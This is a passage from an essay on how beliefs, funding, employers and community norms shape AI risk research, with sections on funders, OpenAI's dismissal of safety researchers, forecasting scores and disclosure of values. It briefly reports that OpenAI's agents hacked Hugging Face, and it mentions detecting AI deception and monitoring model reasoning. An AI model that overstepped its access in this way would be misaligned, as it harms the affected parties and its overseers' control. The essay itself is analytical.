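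This pattern fits the idea that a worldview affects a researcher's purpose more than their topic. Topics also depend on which systems exist. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper, without a matching change in ethics papers. They suspect that AI writing tools may have made everyone's prose more alike. Another possible reason is that both fields now have the same language models to study. They did not examine funding, but they acknowledge that it may be a main cause of hostility between the fields.

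### Who pays for safety and ethics research

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 total. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

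Funders closer to the ethics community have less to spend. Ten American foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 with $500 million over five years. That is $100 million a year, about a tenth of Coefficient Giving's current annual rate. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) offered $10 million for projects led by communities such as workers, artists and students. The gap is smaller than this comparison implies, because many ethics researchers hold university posts and pay for their work from ordinary academic budgets.

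Governments and companies support research on both AI safety and fairness. Canada and Germany are helping to fund Bengio's LawZero, and Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025. In 2019, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each agreed to spend up to $10 million on research on fairness in AI. In 2023, the foundation ran a programme on safe machine learning with Open Philanthropy. Its focus differed with each partner, which suggests that private partners can influence which research public money supports.

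The foundation that controls OpenAI has far more money than any of these. In March, Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* that the foundation would give away $1 billion within a year. Most of this need not go to safety. Fortune (2026) lists health research and AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health among the purposes of the money, and mentions an earlier commitment of $25 billion to similar causes. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* says that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. The foundation now considers alignment only one part of the problem, alongside engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and harm to young people. Its leaders may have learned more about the risks, or their priorities may have shifted as OpenAI became a company with products and a public reputation to protect.

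The amounts could soon be much larger. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since gone public. Much of the money for independent checks on AI companies would then come from people who got rich from those companies. Coefficient Giving already funds Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Even if donors never interfere, a fall in AI share prices could leave investigators short of money just when companies were cutting their own safety work.

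OpenAI argues that alignment needs independent teams whose ideas may not fit "any one organization’s roadmap". But a company that funds such teams still decides which ones to support, so this is a better argument for having several funders than for relying on any one.

### Do grants change what people study?

Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant only 12 days after first discussing the idea. If mathematicians who had never worried about AI switch to safety work and only later come to fear AI, that would be a good example of funding changing researchers' beliefs. The institute is too new for anyone to know whether this will happen.

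The best evidence comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers found that scientists changed their research when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics, but that it took a large amount to produce even a slight change. Grants may have a larger effect in AI. Medical researchers have laboratories and expertise that are hard to replace, while someone who already studies language models can probably switch much more easily from making them faster to making them safer.

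Papers on AI safety have multiplied as funding has grown. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. The share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share on ethics. Silva and Oduro attribute the rise to money and political influence, but ChatGPT was also released in those years, and researchers had much new model behaviour to study. Authors may also have started describing work on robustness as safety because the word had become fashionable.

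Silva and Oduro's main concern is that safety research ignores racism. They found that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. The low count for race is partly due to the definitions, since the language models had to assign each paper to one field and work on discrimination counted as ethics. The finding about metrics is more informative, because automated scores are quick to produce and easy to compare, so researchers under pressure to publish quickly have reason to prefer them to months of interviews, whatever their politics.

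Even where grants do change researchers' topics, the change may also reflect the funder's worldview. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster because its staff and many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and because it wants organisations to be ready for a wave of new donations. The first reason is a belief about AI, and Carlsmith recalls that similar beliefs have guided the foundation for years. A researcher who takes its money may not share those beliefs, but still works on the agenda that follows from them. A funder's worldview can therefore have much more influence than an ordinary researcher's.

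### Companies and universities

In 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues found only small differences between the views of AI researchers in companies and universities, which suggests that employers don't determine researchers' beliefs. Hype was the main worry of 7% of company researchers and 4% of university researchers, and jobs were the main worry of 9% and 7%. Almost no company researchers worried about the environment, and only 2% of university researchers did. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. But the two groups had similar views on whether companies should need permission to train AI on other people's work, and similar shares agreed that most people don't understand AI's potential risks.

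Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable differed from those who didn't by eight percentage points on hype, while company and university researchers differed by three. This counts against a simple version of the rival explanation, but particular employers could still matter a great deal. The survey groups all firms together, so its average could hide the influence of OpenAI or Anthropic on their staff. An employer could also affect whether someone believes in AGI.

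Employers may have more effect on what researchers can study than on what they think. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A university researcher who can't afford to train such a model has to study one a company makes available, or choose another topic. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the companies regulators might want to restrain also control the data researchers need to study them, and pay for much of the research.

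Company research also gets more attention. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they found an average of about 78 citations for the 1,527 company papers and 22 for the 3,578 university papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more and are more insular. Because researchers build on the papers they read, a company can influence the agendas of academics it doesn't employ.

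Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrate on aligning and testing models before release, while research on bias now comes only from academics. They blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product treats customers unfairly. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because universities also published little on risks that arise after release, such as misinformation, persuasion, and errors in medicine or finance. Only 6% of university papers dealt with these risks, compared with 4% of company papers. Academics may lack the data to study them, or they may follow the companies' lead.

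The narrowing of AI research as a whole has a similar explanation. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies that found research concentrating on fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies took part. Companies have an interest in methods that work in their products, but a method that suddenly works far better than the alternatives, as large language models did, would attract researchers at any institution.

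### The dismissals at OpenAI

An employer can also influence an agenda by deciding who stays. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October. A week later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

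The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

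Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The case is evidence against the idea that employees simply adopt their employer's interests, because these three risked their jobs over what they considered good safety practice, or at least over how to do it. But dismissals can make a company's staff more uniform. If people who disagree leave and cautious colleagues learn to avoid outside evaluators, the company's research will change even if nobody changes their beliefs.

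It should be possible to check whether that happened by counting how often OpenAI's safety staff published with outside groups in the years before and after October 2026, and comparing the change with those at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A drop only at OpenAI would support the researchers' fear, though the company might have changed its publication policy for other reasons.

### What a causal study would look like

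In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin separated the influence of powerful people from changes in the evidence. They identified nearly 13,000 eminent life scientists, 452 of whom died prematurely between 1975 and 2003, and compared the specialised fields in which those 452 had worked with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive. A sudden death doesn't change what is true about cells or genes, so if a field changes direction afterwards, the scientist's presence had probably been preventing that change.

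After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. In a field with 20 papers a year from collaborators and 80 from others, that would mean about 16 and 86, so the total would hardly change but a larger share would come from outsiders. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Fewer newcomers entered fields where the star's collaborators controlled journals or grant committees. This suggests that access to funding and publication partly explains when outsiders enter a field, although they may also have respected the star too much to compete.

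The result shows that established leaders can keep an agenda in place for reasons other than evidence. It doesn't show whether they do so because of their worldview, their power or both, and AI research may not work like the life sciences.

An equivalent study of AI would be hard. Azoulay and his colleagues needed hundreds of deaths over almost three decades to detect these effects, and AI safety has been a sizeable field for only a few years. Resignations are more common than deaths but less useful, because people choose when to resign, often over the disagreements researchers would want to measure. Moves between institutions have the same drawback. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) made a sensible start by matching academics who moved to industry with similar academics who stayed, but it measured how much they published, not whether they changed topic. People who want to move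 may also already differ from those who stay in what they want to study.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 may be the best opportunity so far to test whether funding affects researchers' beliefs as well as their agendas. The fund had promised more than $100 million to researchers and organisations, many of them working on AI, and it failed because of misconduct at FTX, not because of its grantees' findings. A study could compare AI researchers who lost promised money with similar researchers funded by other sources. If those who lost money changed topic but kept their risk estimates, funding would appear to shape agendas but not beliefs. If their risk estimates also fell, that would support the claim that institutions shape beliefs.

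Even this case has complications. Other funders rescued some of the grantees, which would make the effect of losing money look smaller. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so anyone studying the case would have to assume that ChatGPT affected both groups equally. They would need to cover online forums as well as papers. Most importantly, they would need to know what people believed before November 2022. Unless somebody surveyed those people at the time, their old posts and applications are the only record.

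## What can correct for worldview in judging risk

Beliefs, money and colleagues can all bias a researcher's risk estimates. Some remedies are meant to improve individual judgment, while others are meant to organise a field so that people's remaining biases do less damage. Experimenters have tested only a few of these remedies.

### Information and argument

If people misjudge a danger because they haven't seen the arguments about it, reading those arguments should help. Field tested this in the second part of the survey of AI experts. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four short passages assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* news story about blocking malicious uses of AI, did not discuss AGI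 or extinction and served as the comparison.

The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field suggests that robust worldviews made them resist persuasion. The experiment is too small to support that explanation, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, a difference of half a point on a five-point scale could easily go undetected. A passage that takes under five minutes to read is also a weak test of views that someone has held for years.

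In written objections, one respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another wrote that nobody with a scientific mind would extrapolate from a graph. Both rejected the kind of reasoning they had been given, so more passages of the same kind would probably not have persuaded them.

A longer event had a clearer effect on a general audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and Soares took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same questions before and after. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5%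 to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

The study had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares wrote it themselves. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although they answered anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unpersuaded. The audience rated its familiarity with the subject only after the talk, which could have changed what people thought expertise required.

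Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that experts are closed-minded, because under Bayes' rule an argument that someone has already taken into account should not change their beliefs again. It would be more worrying if Field's respondents didn't change their beliefs, since most of them were barely familiar with instrumental convergence, but that experiment was too small to measure whether they did.

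Neither study shows that anyone's judgment became more accurate. An hour with a persuasive sceptic might have moved the same newcomers just as far in the other direction and left them just as confident. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to hear one speaker or the other.

### Keeping score

Scoring forecasts against what happens measures accuracy directly. The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

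Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, so those who want a good score have no reason to sound more alarmed or calmer than they are. A forecaster who believes that rain is 80% likely, and says so, expects to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on average. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging at 60% would worsen the expected score to 0.20.

Practice and training can improve scores on short-range questions. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Scoring forecasts can also reveal mistaken views of AI progress. For example, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of its gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84,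 where 1 is the worst possible.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes fails for the risks that divide the camps most. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until then, and nobody will be left to score it if humanity dies out. Even if humanity survives, the scores will barely differ. On a scale where zero is perfect, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.12% would score almost exactly zero, and a concerned forecaster who put it at 20% would score 0.04, which is also excellent. Survival would also be weak evidence against the higher forecast, because a world that really faced a 20% risk would survive four times out of five.

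Small probabilities are hard to check even when events repeat. Suppose one person gives each of 300 similar and independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of the 300 happens, that outcome is only about 15 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first. The arrival of superintelligence can't be repeated, so estimates of its risk can't be checked even this way.

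Forecasters have tried two ways to assess long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcome. One is to trust the long-range forecasts of people who do well on short-range questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute has so far found no link between short-range accuracy and long-range risk estimates. The other is reciprocal scoring, which the institute used in its 2022 tournament. It rewards people for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say. This encourages careful work if that group's answer is likely to be near the truth, but if both groups share a worldview, it rewards people for predicting the shared bias.

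### Structured disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree beforehand on what the results would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, used it to settle a dispute with Matthew Killingsworth. Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. With Barbara Mellers as referee, the two reanalysed Killingsworth's data and reported in 2023 that happiness keeps rising with income for most people but levels off among the unhappiest fifth.

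Both men could reach an answer because they accepted the same data. The participants in the 2023 debate on AI risk had no data about 2100, and they hardly converged. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics would mostly be swayed by lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power, whereas the concerned group would mostly be swayed by news about alignment. Research that settles one group's doubts may therefore leave the other unmoved. A funder who wants evidence that sceptics would accept should pay for tests on real systems before more theory.

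The record also makes it harder for participants to change their criteria later, because in 2030 researchers can compare how far each participant's estimate moved with how far that person had said it would.

Nobody yet knows whether disagreements about AI are unusually hard to resolve. The institute suggests repeating the exercise on a subject as divisive as AI. If equally able people also failed to converge on the risk of nuclear war, for example, the obstacle would probably be long-range forecasting in general rather than anything specific to beliefs about AI. The institute also suggests trying smaller groups that meet in person and work together for longer.

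### Declaring values and interests

Researchers who can't remove their values from their work can at least state them. *The importance of values for science* (Douglas, 2023) argues that they should be more open about the values behind their choice of questions, methods and standards of proof, so that the public can base its trust on those values as well as on expertise.

*Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) proposes that AI researchers write positionality statements, in which they reflect on how their training, experiences and goals might affect their work. They would not have to reveal their race, gender or other sensitive facts. In a paper on loss of control, for example, researchers might say that they expect AGI within five years and give great weight to future generations.

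*Positionality and Its Problems* objects that researchers write positionality statements from the same limited position the statements are supposed to expose, so readers can't rely on them. It adds that science can reduce bias without anyone knowing the researchers' biographies. Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, worry that confessing privilege advertises and reinforces the hierarchies it is meant to challenge. *Positionality statements in science* accepts that people will sometimes misjudge their own influence on a study, but argues that writing the judgment down lets others scrutinise it.

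Experiments have mostly measured whether disclosing values affects trust in scientists. In *Values in environmental research* (2017), Elliott, McCright and colleagues told people about a fictional scientist who had studied bisphenol A, a chemical in many plastics. In *Values disclosures and trust in science* (2022), Hicks and Lobato repeated the experiment with 988 Americans. Some participants saw a slide on which the scientist said that either public health or economic growth should be a top national priority, while others saw the same slide without that statement.

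Disclosing a value lowered trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the original data, but by only 0.12 points in the replication, which could easily be chance. Hicks and Lobato suggest that the pandemic may have made people used to scientists saying that health matters. The scientist's conclusion had a much larger effect: finding the chemical harmless lowered trust by a full point. Liberals heavily outnumbered conservatives in the sample, so the result may not hold for the whole country.

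Disclosing a personal stake in research can make some readers trust the researcher more and others less. In *When research is me-search* (Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer, 2021), 621 people read proposals for research on queer employees or on attitudes to vegans, in which the researcher said either that they belonged to the group or that they didn't. Readers who sympathised with the group trusted a member more than an outsider, while unsympathetic readers tended to trust a member less. In the experiment on vegans, the disclosure also affected readers' opinion of the whole field. By analogy, a safety researcher who declares a commitment to longtermism may gain trust among longtermists and lose it among people who dislike them, without helping either group judge the work.

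The best evidence on judgment comes from a randomised trial in medicine, reported in *The impact of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John et al., 2019), which used real papers and real reviewers. Telling reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest had no effect on their ratings of the papers' quality. The reviewers considered conflicts important and believed they could correct for them, but when they estimated the score they would have given without the disclosure, the average was 2.67, almost the same as the 2.69 they had given with it. UCSF, one of the universities involved, said in its announcement, *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019), that the likely reason is that reviewers had no clear guidance on how to use the information.

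Knowing that an author is a longtermist, or owns shares in an AI company, doesn't tell a reviewer how much to adjust the author's risk estimate. A more useful disclosure would separate the author's initial estimate from the strength of the new evidence. For example, an author might write, "I began at 1%, and this experiment moved me to 3%." This implies that the result is about three times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. A reader who began at 20% can multiply their own odds by the same factor and arrive at about 43%. The author's worldview may affect the factor too, but readers can see the number and dispute it.

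### Rules for criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals, because other people are better placed to notice a person's assumptions. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she gives four norms for a community whose criticism works:

- It has recognised places where members can publish criticism.
- Its members change their views in response to criticism over time.
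- It has public standards that critics can appeal to.
- It treats qualified people as intellectual equals, whatever their wealth or position, though it can give more weight to those who know more. Longino calls this "tempered equality".

The AI safety community does fairly well at airing criticism and revising its views. Criticism appears on its forums within hours, and its forecasters revise their predicted dates in public. It does worse on equality, because it has few large funders and limits who can join the Alignment Forum.

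The AI ethics community has peer-reviewed conferences and some clear public standards, such as measuring error rates for each group of people. It also goes further than most sciences in treating people as intellectual equals, because it gives weight to what harmed people know. It is weakest at responding to evidence about what AI can do. Bender's view of language models, for example, has not changed.

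Accelerationists mostly argue through manifestos, podcasts and social media, where they don't have to answer critics. Andreessen's manifesto contains no risk estimate, so opponents have no figure to challenge. Buterin's reply was the kind of criticism from a sympathiser that Longino's norms are meant to encourage, but he had to start his own programme to pursue it.

The safety and ethics communities lack shared standards for evidence. They weigh interviews and extrapolations so differently that each can ignore the other's criticism while meeting its own standards.

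Interested parties can also abuse the duty to respond. Tobacco companies spent decades paying for research that cast doubt on the harm from smoking, and scientists who had to answer every objection would have had little time for anything else. AI companies can afford to fund similar research. A community therefore has to decide which critics deserve an answer, and its worldview is bound to affect that decision.

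### When bias helps a field

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that choices that are reasonable for each scientist can be bad for science. Suppose ten researchers want a reliable way to detect when an AI is deceiving its developers. If all ten study the network's internals, they succeed with probability 0.60. If a few of them test the AI's behaviour instead, the first approach succeeds with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.30. If the two outcomes are independent, both approaches fail with probability 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.315, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.685.

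The field does better if researchers divide between the two approaches, yet a researcher who only wants to back the likelier one will always choose the first. Those who work on the second need another reason. Kitcher observed that ambition can be one, since a scientist may win more credit in a less crowded area. A worldview can also lead researchers to the second approach, if their general beliefs about AI make them overrate its chances. By working on it, they raise the field's chances of success from 0.60 to 0.685.

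The benefit of splitting disappears if the two approaches tend to succeed or fail together. For example, two methods that both rely on a model not knowing it is being tested could fail at the same time. With these numbers, splitting is worse than not splitting once the chance that both approaches succeed exceeds 0.25. That chance is 0.165 if they are independent.

Splitting researchers between approaches also fails when an approach needs many people. If losing a few colleagues cut the first approach's chance of success to 0.40, the combined chance would be only 0.58. The model also includes only successes, not harms. If one group's experiment could release something that harms everybody, adding that group may make matters worse even if its idea is good.

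The model also assumes that everyone wants the same result and would recognise it. That is roughly true of two teams trying to detect deception, but not of the safety and ethics communities as wholes, because a fair hiring program does nothing to prevent loss of control, and a perfectly obedient AI may obey an unjust employer. How to divide money between those aims is a moral question that we can't answer with Kitcher's arithmetic.

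Disagreement also has to end at some point. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), with stomach ulcer research as an example. A large study in 1954 seemed to show that bacteria did not live in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that they cause ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s. In Zollman's simulations, a group avoids abandoning a good idea too early if its members hold extreme beliefs or hear little about one another's results. If both are true, the group may never settle on the right answer. Researchers on AI risk are close to that combination, since many have strong priors and relatively few safety researchers write papers with ethics researchers. By this reasoning, they would gain more from better communication than from more diversity.

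### Working on shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the safety and ethics communities deal with their differences. In radical confrontation, each tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, people avoid the subject and say they are just doing technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, the two communities attend the same conferences but sit in separate sessions, with one handling fairness and the other alignment. In critical bridging, they state their disagreements openly and work together where both could benefit.

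They prefer bridging, and recommend starting from problems that both communities already study and setting aside the philosophical differences. Misleading benchmarks are one such problem. A safety researcher wants a benchmark that detects dangerous abilities and an ethics researcher wants one that detects unfair results, but neither can trust the scores if the answers were in the model's training data. Joint work gives people with different priors the same data to interpret.

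Safety and ethics researchers could also exchange methods. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, a technique that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in ethics papers. Ethics researchers could use it to check whether a hiring system hides its use of an applicant's race. Safety researchers could learn from ethics researchers to involve affected people, for example by asking the staff who supervise AI agents which failures they see and which ones they have stopped reporting.

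Some institutions already bring the two sides together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, and suggest joint doctoral programmes and shared standards for peer review. They offer no evidence that such bodies change how anyone judges risk. The two sides can easily attend the same conference and still keep to themselves. A simple check would be to count the papers at the association's meetings that have authors from both sides, and to see whether those authors go on working together.

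Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that bridging the camps has drawbacks. Confrontation can reveal assumptions and power relations that polite cooperation leaves hidden, and a compromise can let a company advertise its ethics or safety while changing little. When the camps want incompatible things, such as publishing a model's weights and keeping them secret, they will still need a political decision even if they share a research problem.

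### Asking the public

If ranking risks requires value judgments, researchers have no special authority to make them for everyone. Medicine shows that consulting other people can change priorities. Since 2004 the James Lind Alliance in Britain has brought patients, carers and clinicians together to choose the most important unanswered questions about treatments. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared those choices with registered trials and found that patients and clinicians were much more interested in non-drug treatments than research funders were. Drugs featured in 18% of the alliance's priorities, 37% of non-commercial trials and 86% of commercial ones.

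AI companies have tried something similar on a smaller scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Around half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. But Anthropic had chosen the question, so participants could say how the chatbot should behave but not whether the company should build more powerful systems. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 that such exercises can become "participation-washing", where an organisation appears democratic without giving up any control.

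Poll results also depend on who is asked. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. Neither group had to give anything up by agreeing, so the answers are weak evidence of how people would divide a budget. A citizens' assembly requires more of its members, who are chosen at random and study a subject for several days before voting. But the Harvard event suggests that newcomers can change their minds within an hour, so whoever picks an assembly's speakers could strongly influence its conclusions. Organisers can reduce that danger by letting each camp choose its own speakers.

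Other critics doubt that the public can judge technical claims. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that everyone has a right to take part in political decisions about technology, but only people with relevant knowledge should settle the technical questions. An assembly could reasonably decide how much economic growth to give up for a given reduction in risk, but many of its choices would depend on whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, which it has no good way to determine.

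Longtermists also object that most of the people they worry about don't exist yet and can't take part in discussions. One partial answer is to ask others to speak for them. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its plans as if they were living in 2060. These residents favoured more ambitious long-term projects than those who spoke for themselves. But they were still guessing what people in 2060 would want, and a group asked to speak for the unemployed or the wrongly arrested might have shifted its priorities just as much.
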